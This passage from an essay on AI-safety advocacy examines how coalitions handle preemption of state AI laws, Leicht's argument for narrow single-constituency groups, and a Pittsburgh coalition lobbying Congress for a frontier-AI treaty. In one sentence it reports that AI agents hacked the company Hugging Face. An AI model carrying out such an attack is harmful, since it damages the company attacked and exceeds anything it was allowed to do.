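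No AI coalition seems to have published the terms on which a member would leave. The closest thing is a warning to an ally in Congress. On 21 May 2026, a coalition that had spent a year fighting preemption wrote to Representative Lori Trahan, urging her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws" (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The demand was specific enough to make it clear that she went against it two weeks later with the Great American AI Act. She eventually dropped the override of state laws, though many other people had also pressed her to do so.

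The word "any" would have forced an extinction-focused group bound by that line to oppose September's Senate draft, which paired an override with a power to block dangerous models. A pause group could write narrower terms before it joins a coalition, when it probably has the most bargaining power. It might promise to withdraw its name from any joint bill that overrides state limits on training, and reserve the right to campaign for a pause on its own. New York's coalition against fracking took the simpler approach of uniting only groups that supported a complete ban, though the state's long review gave it time that a pause group won't have.

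### Separate organizations

To avoid the problem, Leicht wants narrow organizations instead of a single movement, each able to speak credibly for one group, such as workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. His example is Encode, which has combined its standing as a youth organization with work on legislation against sexual abuse images of children. He argues that a narrow group is harder to capture because it doesn't have to keep changing its platform. If it is not recognizably a safety group, its mistakes also do less harm to the safety organizations that work with it.

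This would protect the experts' demand by keeping it away from the crowd, but the demand would then lack the crowd's support. Encode's legislation can pass while training continues, and Leicht expects such groups to provide "cloud cover and political muscle" for one policy fight at a time. A treaty would need that support for years, on a subject that most of the narrow groups were not formed to address. Leicht's own complaint about astroturfing could also apply to this arrangement. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes. If the same few donors funded the youth, artists' and workers' groups, those officials could say that the variety was fake.

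### The Pittsburgh coalition

In February 2026 Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition to press for federal legislation and an international treaty on frontier AI. The coalition falls between a national movement and a single-constituency group. In April he told readers of PublicSource, a local newsroom, that it was nonpartisan and "not anti-AI". Its members have included an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats, the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union.

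The partners join a coalition that already has its demand, so there is no joint platform to negotiate. The founder's account, *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, puts the work at two to six hours a week. He expected to need at least 15 organizations before anyone took him seriously. Recruitment slowed early, for reasons he doesn't know, but a small list was enough to get a meeting. A House member's aide said he had been urging his boss to take extinction seriously, but the boss kept replying that he needed to see it was a top priority for his constituents. After AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, the office's AI specialist met the founder for a longer discussion.

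By the time he wrote his account, the coalition had produced no law and no public statement from a politician. The partners lend their names but show little sign of spending staff time or money on the treaty, so they have not fully adopted the demand. Supporting a treaty may also be easier for a musicians' union than for an electricians' union, whose members build data centers. One of the listed partners is partisan, which the coalition could balance by recruiting Republicans.

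The founder asks for a treaty modeled on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. He also asks for a nonbinding resolution saying the United States should work toward one, partly to learn which politicians are willing to coordinate. He might learn less from the vote than he hopes because, as with the nuclear freeze, politicians risk very little by supporting a nonbinding resolution.
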